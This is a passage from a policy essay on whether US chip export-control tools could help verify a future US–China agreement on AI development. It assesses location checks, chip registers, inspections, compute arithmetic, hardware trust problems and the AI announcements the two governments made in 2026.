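The second step relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally ended. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the rule had sorted countries into tiers. Countries in the second tier could buy limited numbers of chips, and from 2026 some of their data centres would have had to meet strict security requirements. BIS never enforced the rule, so no data centre ever had to buy secure hardware because of it.

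The Chip Security Act could take its place, but its stronger mechanisms would be optional and years away. BIS could act sooner by attaching conditions to licences for the five countries it singled out in November. It has used export rules to reward better security before. In 2016 it exempted data encrypted to a high standard from some export restrictions, and according to rebuilding.tech, all the major American cloud companies now offer storage that qualifies. However, good encryption was already widely available in 2016, whereas nobody yet sells a flexHEG.

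Petrie and colleagues think the full design could take several years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Little of the funding for this research has come from export enforcement so far. Scher and Thiergart wrote their study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports, and Longview offered its grants for secure hardware mainly because of catastrophic risks.

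### What an agreement would have to check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that nobody is using chips in undeclared ways, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They therefore need to know where the declared chips are, whether there are others, and what the chips compute. The table gives an assessment of how far each export-control tool would help.

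| Export-control tool | Where declared chips are | Whether undeclared chips exist | What chips compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based checks | roughly | no | no |
| On-site inspections | yes | only at the sites visited | very little |
| Short-notice requests to send in a chip | yes, for the chips chosen | no | no |
| Register of exported chips | as reported by owners | partly, if it shows that chips are missing | no |
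| Checks on buyers and their owners | no | partly, by exposing front companies | no |
| Audits of cloud companies' sales | no | no | how much, but not what |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | roughly | no | how busy the chips are |
| Rewards for informants | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |

Export-control tools are most useful for locating declared chips, which is probably the easiest of the three tasks. Only informants could help with all three, and inspectors cannot count on one coming forward.

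The table also overstates how useful the tools would be, because US export rules do not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself. An agreement between the two countries would mostly concern those chips. BIS could have excellent information about data centres in Malaysia and still know nothing useful about one in Guizhou that ran on Huawei's chips. Chinese inspectors would want information about data centres in Texas.

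The technology could spread to chips that aren't legally required to have it. If Nvidia put the same firmware on every chip, chips in Texas would also be able to answer pings. Chinese designers would still have to add something similar to their own chips, and American export rules give them no reason to.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how developers use thousands of chips over several months, and call them layers. Three are technical: security features in the chip, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If governments fully developed all six layers, each could verify compliance on its own, and anyone cheating would have to defeat them all.

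Sensors let inspectors account for how a data centre's chips are used. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors re-run random parts of that work on a computer that both sides trust. If the declared work adds up to 235,000 chip-hours and the power readings agree, at most 5,000 chip-hours are left for secret work. Inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work ran, because an owner who exaggerated the time it took could hide another job in the difference.

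Export enforcement supports parts of two layers. Attestation is one of the chip features that the first layer needs. Rewards for informants resemble a whistleblower programme, although an American reward for exposing a Chinese company is very different from a programme that both governments have promised to protect. BIS has little reason to pay for devices that intercept traffic between chips, or for a trusted computer for repeating training runs. Those tools would reveal the most about what the chips compute, but Baker and colleagues report that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

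### Chips that nobody has declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing agreements on AI. Seven include a register of chip locations, so a register built for export enforcement would be useful under almost any of them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is harder than monitoring known chips or tracking new ones from the factory, and that it becomes harder as the number of chips needed to break the rules falls.

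Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by its unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

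How much harm such a site could do depends on the agreement. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. To reach 10^25 operations, the limit in one of the eight proposals, 10,000 of them would need

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about a month.

Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27. The same site would take about eight years to reach it, and a site with 100,000 chips would take nearly ten months. An agreement with a high limit could therefore tolerate some hidden chips, but one with a low limit would be at risk if inspectors missed a single mid-sized building.

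Ordinary export enforcement helps a future agreement even without tools designed for a treaty. If an agreement began tomorrow, inspectors would have to find the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably taken to China. Each smuggling scheme that BIS stops leaves fewer chips to find, which could be export enforcement's most useful contribution to an agreement.

A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips under an international agreement would be giving American prosecutors evidence of a crime, so it would have good reason to hide them. Negotiators might have to promise that nobody would use the declarations to enforce export controls. BIS would probably dislike that promise, and the companies might not believe it.

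Scher and Thiergart would rely more on following chips from the factory than on searching for secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC produces nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A register that began at the factory would also help BIS by showing which chips had never reached their buyer. But the register would have to include Chinese factories to support an agreement with China, and BIS cannot require that.

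### When the opponent is a government

A smuggler has no reason to cheat when it costs more than the chip is worth, as it would if extracting the secret key from a $50,000 chip cost $100,000. But a government might pay that much per chip, or $1 billion in total, to remove 10,000 chips from an inspector's records. It could also order companies to falsify their records, and it would have far more influence than a smuggler over the networks that carry the timed messages.

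Tao Burga, who thinks ping-based location checks would work well against smuggling, warns on rebuilding.tech that relying on them to allow exports to China or Russia would not be safe. He suggests that only a hostile, state-backed group with physical access to the chips may be able to fake the location of thousands of them. Inspectors under an agreement would have to assume they faced such a group. Scher and Thiergart make that assumption and conclude that chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on them to report their own location.

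Even if nobody cheated on the pings, they would also be insufficient for an inspector under an international agreement. BIS can use them to confirm that a chip is not in China, but the inspector would want to know that the chip was still in the declared building and had not been moved to a secret one in the same city.

Physical inspections are the obvious candidate because they need no special features in the chip. Under the low-tech scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, foreign inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start at once if they were willing to let inspectors in. Experience with export audits would help inspectors, particularly in spotting dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

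Inspectors could also limit what the chips do without having to trust the chips themselves. Training a large model across several groups of chips normally requires moving huge amounts of data between the groups, whereas answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still run a finished model but would be little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables, but not to the owner's code.

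Inspections of declared sites do little to reveal undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it had concentrated on mechanical checks of particular facilities. The agency then began to judge each country on a wider range of information. Data-centre inspectors would likewise need intelligence reports, factory records and whistleblowers.

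They would not need to catch every violation. Petrie and colleagues give rough values at which an agreement should hold: at least a 10 per cent chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, at most a 75 per cent chance that a cheat wins the race, and a victory worth about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. Simple arithmetic shows why these values are near the limit. If the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then cheating is worth

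0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01,

which is almost the same as complying. If faster detection cut the cheat's chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth 0.81, and a government would do better to comply. These numbers are guesses, and a government that valued victory at five times the agreement would cheat in either case. But they suggest that an imperfect check could be enough if it raised the alarm early.

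### Keys and servers that a rival controls

Even if American tools were perfectly secure against tampering, China would also object that Nvidia, which puts the keys in its chips, or whoever ran the landmark servers might have given the US government a way to fake the results or collect other information. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in 2025, when location checks were only a proposal. American officials would be just as suspicious of reports from a Huawei chip.

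One possible reply is to let both sides inspect an existing design. The designer would share its documents and source code, and foreign experts would take sample chips apart to check whether they matched the design. Petrie and colleagues think this could build enough trust for a temporary arrangement. Aarne and Petrie doubt it would be enough in the long run, because companies hurry commercial chips to market and design their security for weaker opponents. Experts can also miss a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, and they think similar weaknesses would be harder to spot in a physical enclosure than in a mathematical formula.

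Governments could instead design the hardware together from the beginning and make each side justify every choice to the other. This would make a hidden flaw much harder to introduce, but they would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

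1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63 per cent.

The chance of detection is more than 99 per cent with 5,000 compromised devices and about 10 per cent with 100. Sampling would therefore work fairly well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but would be nearly useless against someone trying to steal a model, because a single compromised device might be enough.

If the two sides could not work together even on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every device could contain both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side could use a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, which is a lot of money but perhaps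 not much for an agreement that governments badly want.

All these replies seem workable in principle, but they require money and political effort that export enforcers have no reason to supply. Aarne and Petrie point out that a mechanism can enforce one country's export controls without being trustworthy to other countries. Once BIS trusts a chip's signature, American demand for making it more trustworthy largely disappears. Foreign customers might demand something better, but publishing the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, as Nvidia has done, gives far less access than letting Chinese engineers take apart the chips it monitors.

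Physical inspections avoid much of this problem because inspectors can bring their own instruments and do not have to rely on the chip's own data. But inspections also require the most access, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its most important data centres unless it is seriously worried about AI.

### Verification and containment

Export enforcement could make an agreement harder to reach by leading Chinese officials to distrust verification. Under export controls, the purpose of a location check is to keep advanced chips out of China. If American negotiators later proposed the same check as a neutral safety measure, their Chinese counterparts might reasonably suspect that its purpose hadn't changed. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further and mostly thought this would push Chinese companies towards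 self-sufficiency. If they are right, more of the chips that an agreement had to cover would be made in China, and American tools cannot check those.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend keeping export controls out of talks on AI safety. They want officials to exchange technical advice on risks such as cyberattacks, without bargaining or a binding treaty. They also warn the United States against using safety talks to hold back Chinese models. Their approach might protect the talks from disputes over chips, but exchanging advice creates no need for verification, because neither side promises anything that the other would want to check.

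Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the United States to tighten export controls while co-operating with China on AI safety. He would keep export controls out of the safety talks but hopes the talks will eventually place some limits on both countries. Those limits would need to be verified, and China would then have to decide whether to accept tools that the United States had developed to keep chips away from it.

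Export controls could also make an agreement easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls reduce the number of governments that have to take part by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries. They add that if the controls and strong security kept the United States far enough ahead, it might not need an agreement, at least for a while. This argument makes sense from an American point of view, but it would hardly persuade China to help develop the tools.

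Verification might look less like containment if China got something in return for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the bans on sales to whole countries. Chinese companies would have a reason to want the checks if proving that they used their chips for permitted work let them buy better ones. The H200 sales would have been a good opportunity to try this on a small scale, but BIS did not make location checks or attestation a condition of sale.

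There is little direct evidence on how much harm enforcement has done. China asked Nvidia about backdoors in products that an American law might control, but that doesn't show how it would respond to checks that applied equally to both countries. Negotiators could reduce suspicion by using new keys and different servers, and by banning the use of treaty data in smuggling cases, but with each change they could reuse less of what export enforcement had paid for.

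### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips.

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that week. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published about this. Neither passage mentions verification, and the two are nearly identical except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI".

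On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same report, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi's view that the countries should work together to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention verification or chips. The next day Bessent said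 the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these commitments requires either government to know where the other's chips are. An incident channel depends on each side being willing to report its own accidents. A promise to involve humans in military decisions would be extremely hard to verify from a chip, because neither its location nor a count of its operations can show whether an officer approved a strike.

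The exchange on testing comes closest to creating a need for verification. If each government later wanted proof that the other's developers had tested a model before release, it would have to know that the tested and released models were the same, which a location check would not show. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the secure computing features already in Nvidia's chips, although they doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. AI companies have their own reason to pay for these features, which also protect models from theft.

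The announcements so far don't show the dialogue leaning towards export controls, although an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that it would, because trade negotiators were coordinating it. BigGo Finance noted that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents discussed AI anyway. This mildly supports McGuire's view that the two policies can coexist, but the presidents are not known to have discussed anything that would require China to accept American checks on its chips.
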